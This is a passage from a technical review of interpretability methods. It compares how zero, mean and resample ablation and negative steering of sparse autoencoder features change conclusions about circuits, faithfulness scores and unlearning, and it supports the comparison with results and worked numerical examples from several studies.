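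Even uniformly random vectors can have consistent effects if they are long enough. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied features behind the personas of Gemma-3-4B-IT. They added each feature's direction at every token, at plus or minus twice its peak activation, and kept the feature if it had a recognisable effect on at least 10 of 12 responses in two or more groups of tests. They then tested 50 random vectors per layer the same way, scaled to match the features' peaks. At the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random vectors passed.

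A consistent change at that strength is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a function. The kind of change was better evidence. Between 69% and 85% of the random vectors that passed had effects too varied or faint to classify, compared with 21–26% of the real features. Some features also made a character behave like the default assistant, which none of the random vectors did.

### What later unlearning experiments compared

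*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) built on the same method, using the base model gemma-2-2b and an autoencoder at layer 7. It raised the activation threshold for clamping slightly above zero so that faint activations would not trigger it. The best run with this rule clamped five features to −300. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 58.6% to 29.9%, close to chance, and accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 57.1% to 55.2%.

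The second method, like the random-direction control, steers along a different direction from those of the features that trigger it. When any of ten biology features is active, it clamps a feature that an automatic labelling system associates with refusal. Clamping that feature to −500 lowered biology accuracy further, to 27.2%, but also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects to 53.5%.

If the label is right, a negative value should make the model less likely to refuse, and it's not obvious why that would make it forget biology. A simpler explanation is that such a large change to the activations at biology tokens disrupts the model's processing of them. The edited model also produced gibberish in a small separate test, which supports this explanation. Steering in a random direction at the same strength would have tested it. Khoriaty and colleagues compared their negative clamps with each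 other and with RMU, but not with zero, so the clamps' success doesn't confirm that negative values are needed.

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested only positive values of M in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They first taught four models facts about fictional authors. To make a model forget one author, they chose the 50 to 500 features whose average activation on that author most exceeded their average on the others, and multiplied each by a factor M that depended on the size of this gap. M ranged from about 0.018 for the most specific feature to 1 for the least specific, so the least specific feature did not change.

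They measured *selectivity*, the rise in loss on the author to be forgotten divided by the rise on authors to be retained. These are the averages for the smallest and largest dictionaries:

| Model | 4,000 features | 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped most in the two larger models. In GPT-2 Large, the most author-specific features in the larger dictionaries also overlapped less with the features active on retained authors, which fits the idea that a larger dictionary can separate one author's facts from another's.

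Selectivity is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how strong the edit was. In GPT-2 Small, the damage to the author being forgotten was about five times smaller with the largest dictionary than with the smallest. The larger dictionary may have split the same information over more features, so that damping a fixed number of them removed less. But from the smallest to the largest dictionary, the damage grew about fivefold in GPT-2 Large and sixteenfold in Llama. These results therefore don't support a general rule that larger dictionaries need stronger edits.

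Hatua and colleagues also discarded the reconstruction error when they passed on the decoded activations, so some of the damage would occur even with no feature damped. They trained their autoencoders on the authors to be retained, and an autoencoder may reconstruct text about unfamiliar authors less well. If so, discarding the error alone would hurt the forgotten author more and push selectivity above 1. Running the decoder with every feature left at M = 1 would measure how much of the result comes from discarding the error.

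### Sweeps in both directions

A sweep that includes positive steering strengths can reveal mistakes that a purely negative sweep would miss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added a multiple of a feature's direction at every token, using both positive and negative strengths. In these sweeps, a strength of 0 means no edit, and zero ablation doesn't correspond to any fixed strength.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active on disclaimers in which the model denies having thoughts or feelings. The experimenters asked the model questions about itself and counted the responses that contained a disclaimer, with 96 responses at each strength:

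| Strength | Responses with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 (no edit) | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

Disclaimers nearly vanish at −1000, but they also vanish when the push strengthens the feature, so testing only −1000 could mislead a researcher into concluding that the feature produces them. Both edits are very strong compared with the state's average length, which was 1,577 on the test prompts and about 840 on the tokens the model generated. Either extreme may stop the disclaimers simply by moving the model away from its usual way of answering.

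Another Qwen feature had the effect expected from its label. The share of responses with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% with no edit and 98.6% at +500, then fell to 91.7% at +1000. A steady rise across both signs is better evidence for the feature's role than a fall on the negative side alone. This check is less useful when the behaviour is already near its maximum, because positive steering can't increase it much.

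Negative steering can also introduce new behavior. In Gemma-2-2B, steering a disclaimer feature at −200 lowered the share of responses with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written mostly in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. The text was as varied as normal and mostly free of repeated phrases, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the change. It resembles the switch from A to C in the multiple-choice sweep, where the model also moved to a different, well-formed output. Danilov and colleagues likewise found that negatively steering some features for vivid storytelling brought back the default assistant.

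Standard detectors can miss text that has broken down. At +500 on the Qwen disclaimer feature, a detector for repeated words and very short outputs flagged nothing. A stricter check, which also covered repeated phrases and narrow vocabulary, found only 12 of the 96 responses intact, compared with 89 without the edit. Experiments that rely on the simpler detector may be reporting damage as a change in behaviour.

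No single steering strength suits every feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced basic steering results on Llama 3.1 and found that they depended heavily on the strength, the layer and the context. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that how crowded the decoder directions are around a feature partly predicts how much steering it needs. The rank correlation was at most about 0.55 in absolute value for the Gemma models and 0.27 for a Llama model, so an experimenter would still have to test a range of strengths.

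### Where zeroing has an effect

Setting features to zero was enough to produce a measurable effect in one experiment on a much larger model. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B how to do everyday things such as organising a closet, while steering its activations towards an unrelated topic. The model sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started its answer again. A second model read each response and counted the attempts.

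McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activations differed between answers paired with their own questions and answers they had shuffled onto other questions. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the share of responses with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, a reduction of about 25%. Each condition had roughly 4,900 responses, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. When they instead zeroed random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly, the share was 7.9%, slightly above the original. The quality of first attempts barely changed in either case.

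On 20 new questions, zeroing the 26 features lowered the share from 9.6% to 5.9%. This is a drop from about 23 responses to 14, so it is only suggestive. Zeroing only the 18 features that were more active on mismatched answers, or only the other 8, lowered the share by a similar amount. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the set contributes to restarts, but little evidence about what each feature does.

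This result need not contradict the multiple-choice sweep, because the two experiments measured different effects. Farrell and colleagues tested whether the edit changed one confident answer, while McKenzie and colleagues measured the rate of an uncommon behaviour, restarts, which fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. That fall lowers the log-odds by about 0.32. The same change in log-odds would take an answer with a probability of 99% down to 98.6%, which Farrell and colleagues could reasonably have described as no noticeable change. Zero ablation could therefore have been equally strong in both experiments, with an effect that only McKenzie and colleagues were able to detect.

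The number of edited features is another difference, as a list of the values tried makes clear:

| Experiment | Features edited | New values | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues, single feature | 1 | 0 to −200 | Answer to one question |
| Farrell and colleagues, groups | 10 to 50 | −1 to −100 | Accuracy |
| Khoriaty and colleagues, best run of the first method | 5 | −300 | Accuracy |
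| Hatua and colleagues | 50 to 500 | 0.018 to 1 times the original | Loss |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 26 | 0 | Rate of restarts |

Only the single-feature sweep includes both zero and negative values. Zero or near-zero values had a clear effect only in experiments that edited dozens of features or more, and their clearest failure came from editing a single feature.

Redundancy could explain this pattern. Danilov and colleagues report that in a preliminary check, zeroing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They suggest that near-duplicate features remain, and that the model may read the same information again at another token. If so, zero ablation of one feature gives many false negatives, and steering avoids them because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies.

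The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the behaviour depends on the feature. If the main evidence for this is that steering produces the behaviour, a failed ablation might instead mean that the feature can cause the behaviour but normally doesn't. Danilov and colleagues don't give counts for the preliminary check, so we can't tell from it how often each explanation holds.

Results from joint steering support the idea that features are redundant in one model, but fit it less clearly in another. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three features at a strength of −500 each. Steering any one of them alone left answers to practical questions intact. Steering all three together produced broken answers in 7 of 72 cases, such as recipes with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Doubling the strength on one feature, which makes an edit of about the same total size, caused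 this failure in 1 of 90 cases. Steering five unrelated sets of three features caused it in none of 360 responses.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, steering one feature more strongly in the negative direction did nearly as much damage as steering three features with an edit of the same total size. In this model, editing a group seems to work better mostly because the edit is larger. The same could be true of setting a group of features to zero, since removing 26 contributions usually changes the state more than removing one.

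These explanations would be fairly easy to separate using the questions that Farrell and colleagues selected. An experimenter could set 1, 10 and 50 biology features to zero and record the log-odds of the correct answer each time. If the log-odds fell a little with one feature and much further with 50, the first ablation likely seemed to fail because of redundancy or the size of the edit. Zeroing equally large groups of unrelated features would help tell those two apart. If the log-odds hardly moved even with 50, the switch at −20 would look more like an effect of the negative push itself.

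## How zero, mean and resample ablation change the verdict on a circuit

The experiments so far mostly edit a few features and measure what the model loses. To test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers instead ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is the circuit's *faithfulness*. The choice of baseline matters more here because the edit covers most of the model, and anything the ablated parts still supply is credited to the circuit.

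### What each ablation leaves in place

GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To do this, the model has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Suppose one part of the model handles the first task and another part handles the second.

Zero ablation removes the signal that a name is due, while mean ablation over similar prompts, or resampling from one of them, preserves it. The three methods also differ in how they affect the information about which name is due. Zero ablation removes it, mean ablation replaces it with a blend of many names, and resampling replaces it with specific information about the wrong names.

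Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on a part at all. Mean ablation tests whether it depends on the part's variation across the reference set, and resampling tests whether the part's value has to come from the current prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that decision as given.

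### Measuring faithfulness

Let M(x) be the full model's logits on a prompt x, and F(x) its logits when everything outside the circuit has baseline values. For a choice between two names, a common measure is

faithfulness = (F(x)_right − F(x)_wrong) / (M(x)_right − M(x)_wrong) × 100%

If the logit for the correct name, "Mary", is 4 higher than the logit for "John" in the full model and 3 higher in the ablated model, faithfulness is 75%. The score exceeds 100% if the ablated parts were reducing this gap, and it is negative if "John" has the higher logit in the ablated model.

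The score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the ablated model's are 3 and 1. Averaging the preferences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on a real circuit. On single prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model hardly preferred either name.

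### One circuit, several scores

The real circuit was one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 for the John and Mary task. They tested it with mean ablation, averaging over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and measured a faithfulness of 87%.

When Miller and colleagues resampled from such prompts instead, faithfulness was systematically lower. The difference was clear when they replaced the whole output of each component outside the circuit (p = 0.00001), but not statistically significant when they replaced individual connections between components. Replacing connections generally gave substantially higher scores. When they replaced connections and used the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the closest match to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%.

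If the rest of the model responded linearly, resampling values from many other prompts would give the same average preference as using the mean of those values. Resampling's lower scores therefore suggest a nonlinear response, provided that both methods draw on the same kind of prompts. Later components may respond to a definite wrong name but only weakly to a blend of names. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts, which fits this explanation because a mean over one prompt is a resample ablation.

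### Which parts belong in the circuit

The baseline can also change which parts a circuit search finds. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection from the input to an attention head carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. A search with zero ablation includes this connection in the circuit because zeroing it destroys the position information, while a search with resample ablation excludes it because resampling leaves that information intact.

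Earlier researchers had run three automatic search methods on this model using resample ablation, but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. All three methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead compared against the circuit that resample ablation requires, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

A trained model gave similar results. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string operations, such as copying, reversing, or swapping the first and last characters. For each operation, they searched for a small set of neurons that preserved the model's output when the rest were set to baseline values. Zero and mean ablation gave circuits of similar size but with notably different neurons, especially for operations on a single string. The neurons differed even where the zero-ablation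 circuit was highly faithful.

Randomness in the search is unlikely to explain why the two baselines give different circuits. When Mondorf and colleagues repeated a search with the same baseline and different random seeds, they reliably got the same circuit. The two baselines probably define different problems with different solutions.

Under mean ablation, the frozen values are in effect part of the circuit. Mondorf and colleagues averaged each neuron over prompts for the same operation, and every copying prompt contains the word "copy". The average could therefore carry the instruction to copy even if no neuron in the circuit detects it. They also ran the copying circuit on swapping prompts while keeping the averages from copying prompts. At the tokens where the two operations give different outputs, the circuit's agreement with the full model was only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mondorf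 and colleagues suggest that the circuit still performs its original function, but the frozen averages may be partly responsible. Running the same circuit with averages from swapping prompts would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Findings that held under mean ablation

Changing the baseline doesn't always change the conclusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests circuits found by two automatic search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, for six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. Some circuits consist of whole components (attention heads and MLPs), and others of individual MLP neurons. The paper first uses zero ablation, then repeats the main tests with mean ablation.

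They measured two properties. *Necessity* is how much more accuracy falls when they ablate the circuit than when they ablate a random set of the same size and type, as a fraction of the original accuracy. The *specificity gap* is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's. The averages were:

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
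|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main conclusion, that neuron circuits are fairly specific to their tasks and component circuits are not, holds under both zero and mean ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for components and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. Some individual results depended more on the baseline. In the two Llama models, the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits fell from 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

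These tests ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model, so they edit a much smaller part of the model than a faithfulness test does. The experimenters also kept each circuit fixed when they changed the baseline. The agreement therefore doesn't conflict with the results of Mondorf and colleagues, who ran a new search for each baseline.

The search may also have made zero and mean ablation more likely to agree. Both search methods score a unit by how much its behaviour differs between a prompt and an altered version of that prompt. A neuron that is equally active on both scores zero and is left out of the circuit, although zero and mean ablation differ most for this kind of neuron. This explanation works less well for a whole MLP, because its output can vary in some directions and stay constant in others.

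### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) explain their choice of baseline in unusual detail in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which makes circuits small enough to understand. One circuit, which chooses between a single and a double closing quote, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. They tested each circuit by fixing every node outside it at that node's mean over the training data.

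Gao and colleagues preferred this to resampling from a paired prompt because pairs can hide part of a mechanism. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The paired prompts differ in the variable's type but use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, so the part of the circuit that copies the name seems unnecessary. In early experiments, resampling from pairs gave good scores much more easily, but they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

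This result from Gao and colleagues seems to contradict Miller and colleagues, who found that resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The reference sets explain the difference. Miller and colleagues used similar prompts for both baselines. Gao and colleagues compared a mean over all kinds of code with values from one nearly identical prompt. The single prompt's values preserve far more of what the task needs. So reporting only that a test used "mean" or "resample" ablation isn't enough, because the reference set can reverse which is stricter.

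Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits fall short of *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. As Gao and colleagues describe it, causal scrubbing has two requirements:

- If an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping one for the other should not hurt performance. For example, if a neuron is above some threshold exactly when a variable holds a string, any natural value above the threshold should work equally well.
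- If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, any value that the node takes on the training data should be an acceptable replacement.

Gao and colleagues tested the first requirement by limiting each node to two values, and only some tasks still worked. For the second requirement, they used a weaker test, replacing irrelevant nodes only with their means. In early experiments, they found the full requirement much harder to satisfy.

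A made-up example shows why a circuit can pass more easily under mean ablation than under resample ablation. Suppose a circuit puts the right answer's logit 3 above the wrong answer's, and a node outside the circuit adds 5 or −5 to that difference, equally often. The node's mean is 0, so under mean ablation the difference is always 3 and the model is always right. Under resample ablation, the difference is 8 half the time and −2 the other half, so the model is wrong half the time. The average difference is 3 in both cases, so reporting only the average would hide these errors.

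Chan and colleagues object that mean ablation can put the model in unnatural states, with unpredictable effects on performance. Gao and colleagues reply that such states should hurt performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The median above 100% that Miller and colleagues found is a reason for caution, because ablation strengthened the preference for the right answer in that case. Chan and colleagues also object that the mean can remove variation that the model relies on. As a partial check, Gao and colleagues ablated the circuit itself, and performance on the tasks collapsed. This shows that the circuits matter, but not that they are complete.

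### Sparse features that dominate the ranking

Another problem with zero ablation of sparse features is that a few features can dominate a ranking for reasons that have little to do with any task. In the GPT-2 ranking from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, zeroing one of the top 50 features raised the loss by an average of 0.0966 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), equivalent to lowering the probability of each correct next token by about 9%.

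The experimenters then excluded every feature that pointed even slightly along the dominant direction of the model's states. This removed only 2.3% of the features, but the average for the new top 50 was 0.0130 nats, equivalent to lowering each probability by about 1.3%.

The dominant direction comes from *massive activations*, which are very large values that early layers write at a few token positions. These values attract attention to those tokens. In GPT-2, about 97% of the variance in the middle layer lies along this direction. At the affected tokens, about 63 of the dictionary's 64 active features are used to reconstruct it. These are the features described earlier that partly cancel one another, so zeroing one breaks the cancellation and does damage.

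Joint ablation supports this explanation. In GPT-2, the separate effects of zeroing each of the top 50 features added up to 4.83 nats, but zeroing together 455 features aligned with the dominant direction raised the loss by only 2.39 nats. If each separate effect measured that feature's contribution, we would expect zeroing the larger group to raise the loss more.

The effect is smaller where one direction accounts for less of the variance. In Gemma-2-9B, where the direction accounts for 70%, excluding the features aligned with it lowered the average only from 0.0180 to 0.0152 nats.

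Features with large zero-ablation effects can also be useless for controlling a specific behaviour. In the earlier verb-form test, resampling five features from the original top 50 never switched the model's preferred form in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the aligned features raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively.

Using the mean instead of zero doesn't solve the problem. The table extends the earlier GPT-2 comparison to Pythia-1.4B. It again shows the share of the top 50 features that have a close match in a separately trained dictionary. The last column is for dictionaries trained on states with the dominant direction removed. The resampling rows are based on rankings of only some of the features.

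| Baseline used for the ranking | Original dictionary | Dominant direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Mean | 2.0% | 92.0% |
| Resample, zeros included | 0.0% | 93.5% |
| Resample, only among positive values | 27.5% | 95.5% |
| The same, at similar token positions | 42.5% | 97.5% |

In the original dictionary, resampling among positive values gives more reproducible rankings, as it did in GPT-2. With the dominant direction removed, all five baselines give reproducible rankings. This suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between baselines came from the dominant direction, though it doesn't prove that the five rankings contain the same features. Checking for such a direction therefore makes sense before interpreting a difference between baselines.

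A feature can also matter for a prompt without being part of a circuit for the whole task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes a test of sparse features in Gemma-2-2B. The test leaves the reconstruction error in place and ablates features by setting them to zero, following Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits.

On the task of choosing between two names, 256 features appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts. Zeroing all of them left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each prompt's highest-scoring 10% of features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The experimenters conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. Mean ablation would probably keep much of the template information that zero ablation removes, but the choice between the two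 methods may hardly matter for these shared features, since zeroing them didn't change the answers.

### When the baselines should agree

As calculated earlier, the three ablations are nearly equivalent for a rare feature if the resampling includes zeros, but they can differ widely for a frequent one. A faithfulness test ablates thousands of features at once, so it usually includes some frequent ones.

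Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by 8 logits. The circuit contributes 5 of these, and rare features outside it contribute 1. The remaining 2 come from an outside feature that is equally active on every prompt of the task but rare in general text. If the contributions simply add up, the results are:

| Values outside the circuit | Remaining preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 63% |
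| Mean over general text | about 5 | 63% |
| Mean over the task's prompts | about 7 | 88% |
| Resampled from the task's prompts | about 7 on average | 88% |
| M = −1 | 2 | 25% |
| M = −5 | −10 | −125% |

The first four scores are all reasonable, and they differ by whether the feature shared by all the task's prompts counts as part of the mechanism. The score under a negative multiple measures something else, because the features outside the circuit then push against the answer. Zero ablation leaves a shortfall of 37.5 percentage points from full faithfulness, and a multiple M leaves a shortfall 1 − M times as large, so M = −1 doubles it. A circuit that produces most of the behaviour on its own can therefore get a low or negative score.

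The tests of attribution graphs instead reverse features inside the circuit. In this example, zeroing the circuit leaves a preference of 3, so the model still gives the right answer. Reversing the circuit with M = −1 leaves 3 − 5 = −2, so the answer changes. Both results are correct. Zeroing shows that the rest of the model is enough to produce the right answer, and reversing shows that the circuit contributes more than the rest does. With M = −5, the answer would change even if the circuit contributed only 1.4 of the 8 logits, because reversing it would leave 6.6 − 7 = −0.4.

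## Which claims about a mechanism survive a change of baseline

A result at M = 0 and a different result at M = −5 can both be correct, because they concern different claims. Six kinds of claim are common in work on circuits, and some depend on the baseline much more than others. Below, A is a feature or group of features, B is a later feature that A may influence, and C is another feature whose importance we compare with A's.

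### A pushes B up or down

Changing the baseline is least likely to overturn claims about the sign of an effect. If B falls as M goes from 1 to 0, A was increasing B on that prompt. If B keeps falling as M goes from 0 to −1, the effect has the same sign outside A's natural range. A is never negative on ordinary text, so only the step from 1 to 0 is direct evidence about such text, but a sign that agrees across both steps is well supported.

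Agreement across baselines adds little evidence when A links directly to B because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, constrained patching nearly guarantees the direction of the change. It adds more when A reaches B through MLPs that are running normally, since their response could level off or reverse.

Some disagreements arise only because the baselines move A by different amounts or in different directions. If A has an activation of 2 and a mean of 3, mean ablation raises it by 1 and zero ablation lowers it by 2. B might then rise by 0.5 under mean ablation and fall by 1 under zero ablation. Dividing the change in B by the change in A removes the disagreement, since both edits give 0.5 per unit.

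In other cases, the baselines really do disagree. In the earlier threshold example, feature E stayed off whether A was present or absent, but reached 4.5 when M was −1. Suppose E adds its activation to B's raw score, and A normally contributes 2. Zeroing A lowers B by 2. With M = −1, B loses 4 from A and gains 4.5 from E, so it rises by 0.5. In this example, zero ablation gives the right sign for a claim about ordinary text, because E is never active on such text. If B rose under zero ablation, that would count against the claim that A's overall effect on B is positive, although A could still excite B directly while inhibiting it more strongly through another path.

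One objection is that B's raw score might move in the expected direction only because the steering vector points partly along B's encoder direction. Danilov and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they measured how far features moved Gemma's later states along an axis from the default assistant to its personas. They steered 40 random features and fitted a line that predicted each one's shift from its cosine similarity with the axis. They credited a feature only with the shift beyond that prediction.

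One feature moved the state towards the assistant by 3.4 standard deviations more than predicted. Another, which made personas describe themselves oddly as AIs, moved it 2.6 standard deviations towards the personas. So a feature's visible effect on the text can be a poor predictor of which way it moves an internal measure. Each figure is the difference between positive and negative steering, so a difference of 2 could mean a shift of 1 each way, or a shift of 2 one way and none the other. Reporting the effects of positive and negative steering separately would distinguish these cases.

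### A acts on the output through B

An experimenter can test this claim by editing A while holding B at its original activation. If most of the effect disappears, most of it was passing through B. Changing M can alter the answer even when the route stays the same.

Suppose removing A lowers the answer's score by 4 points: 3 because B falls from 10 to 6, and 1 through a direct link. As in the earlier example, B reaches zero once M is negative enough and can't fall further:

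| M | Loss through B | Direct loss | Share through B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| −1 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| −5 | 7.5 | 6 | 56% |

The lower share at M = −5 reflects only the dose. But if holding B fixed had no effect on the result at M = 0, that would refute the claim for this prompt, whatever happened at M = −5. If holding B fixed mattered only at negative values of M, the route through B might exist only under reversal.

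Holding B at 10 while A is absent is an unusual combination, so the result could be an artefact. To check this, we can make the opposite edit, leaving A unchanged and setting B to 6, its value when A was zero. If B accounts for 3 of the 4 points, this edit should lower the score by about 3.

Measuring only the output can't show which route an effect took. Grant and colleagues note that a change can disturb the calculations inside a block of layers without affecting the block's output, so it may be harmless for a claim about the output but harmful for a claim about B. Searching for an edit that works increases the risk of finding one that works through the wrong route. Liu and Chen used an optimiser to search for effective directions in models with planted hidden pathways that pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of the optimiser's successes depended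 mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. An experimenter who tunes M could similarly reject strengths that push later features outside their usual range.

### The behaviour needs A

*Necessity* means that the behaviour fails without A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual view that ablation suggests necessity on the inputs tested, while steering suggests that a feature is sufficient in a particular context. Zero ablation is therefore the natural test of necessity, but its result depends on what "without A" includes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, treats a large effect from zeroing a head as evidence of necessity only "under complete removal", which includes losing the head's average output.

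If zeroing A breaks the behaviour but mean ablation doesn't, the behaviour may depend on A's usual contribution but not on the information A carries about this prompt. If resampling from a similar prompt has no effect, the two prompts may share what the behaviour depends on. Neither result refutes the finding from zero ablation.

Zeroing features and reversing their signs sometimes support the same conclusion. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) tested both on the most active sparse features in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that either change made image classification much less accurate. This supports the claim that classification depends on those features as a group, though removing an equally large part of the model's state in another direction might also do considerable damage.

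An effect that appears only at M = −5 shows that A's direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the behaviour needs A. The usual defence of using a negative value is that near-duplicates of A hide the effect of removing it, and the negative value compensates for them.

But if the defence is right, the model still behaves normally when A alone is missing, so it doesn't need A. It may need at least one of A and its near-duplicates, and zeroing them all would test that directly. Ameisen and colleagues call necessity "a somewhat restrictive notion" because a mechanism can matter without being strictly necessary when several work in parallel. That is a good reason to claim that A *contributes*, and small effects of zero ablation can support that claim too.

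*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of redundancy among attention heads. GPT-2's preference for the right name in the John and Mary task is normally 2.57 logits. Removing the three heads that mainly write the name changes this by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed the main heads but held the identified backups at their original outputs, the preference fell sharply, which shows that the backups had been protecting the answer by changing their outputs in response to the loss.

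Negative steering may not reveal this kind of redundancy. Suppose A contributes 4 points to an answer, and a backup contributes nothing until A falls below 4. The table compares a backup that fills the whole gap with one that can contribute at most 4:

| M | From A | Unlimited backup | Total | Limited backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | −4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

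With the unlimited backup, no value of M changes the total. With the limited backup, M = −1 happens to give the same total as removing both A and the backup. The defence therefore works only for some kinds of redundancy, and an experimenter can't know in advance which kind is present.

### A matters more than C

With a linear response, zero ablation and M = −1 give the same ranking, because reversal doubles every effect. Other edits can change the order. Suppose A and C have the same effect per unit, A has an activation of 8 and a task mean of 7, and C has an activation of 3 and a mean of 0:

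| Edit | Effect of A | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 3 |
| M = −1 | 16 | 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 3 |
| M = −1 for A, M = −5 for C | 16 | 18 |

Under mean ablation, C ranks higher because it accounts for more of what is particular to this prompt, so the change in ranking reflects a real difference between two kinds of importance. In the last row, C ranks higher only because it received a more negative factor. Researchers who tune M for each group until the group's effect is visible can't use those effects to rank the groups.

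A large difference between components can survive a change of baseline. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 into 24 groups of components and tested them on factual recall. The MLP in the first layer ranked highest under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in values from another prompt, although the sizes of the effects depended on the method. Agreement on the top-ranked group is only weak evidence that the methods would agree on the order of lower-ranked groups with similar effects.

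The baseline can also affect which scoring method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods for scoring the importance of parts of a language model. Some gradient-based methods did well when the experimenters replaced parts with values from another prompt but much worse when they set the parts to zero. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested more than 15 scoring methods on image classifiers, using over 2,000 images, and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. Pixels are not sparse features, but the problem is similar because what counts as important depends on the replacement value.

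A ranking of features is fairly safe when the top feature has a much larger effect than the others under every reasonable baseline. If the order changes with the baseline, it is better to state the baseline in the claim, for example "feature A matters more than feature C when we replace each with its task mean".

### Without A, the model would answer X

This claim depends heavily on the baseline because each baseline defines "without A" differently. The following example shows why the model's answer when A is reversed is weak evidence about its answer when A is absent.

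Suppose a model chooses between answers P, Q and R. Without A, their logits are 2, 3 and 1. When active, A adds 4 to P and subtracts 3 from R:

| A's activation | Logits for P, Q, R | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original (M = 1) | 6, 3, −2 | P, 95% |
| Zero (M = 0) | 2, 3, 1 | Q, 67% |
| Reversed (M = −1) | −2, 3, 4 | R, 73% |

Both edits correctly show that A supports P over the other answers. But R becomes the top answer after reversal only because A normally counts against it. The same may be true of the answer of 98 in the addition example.

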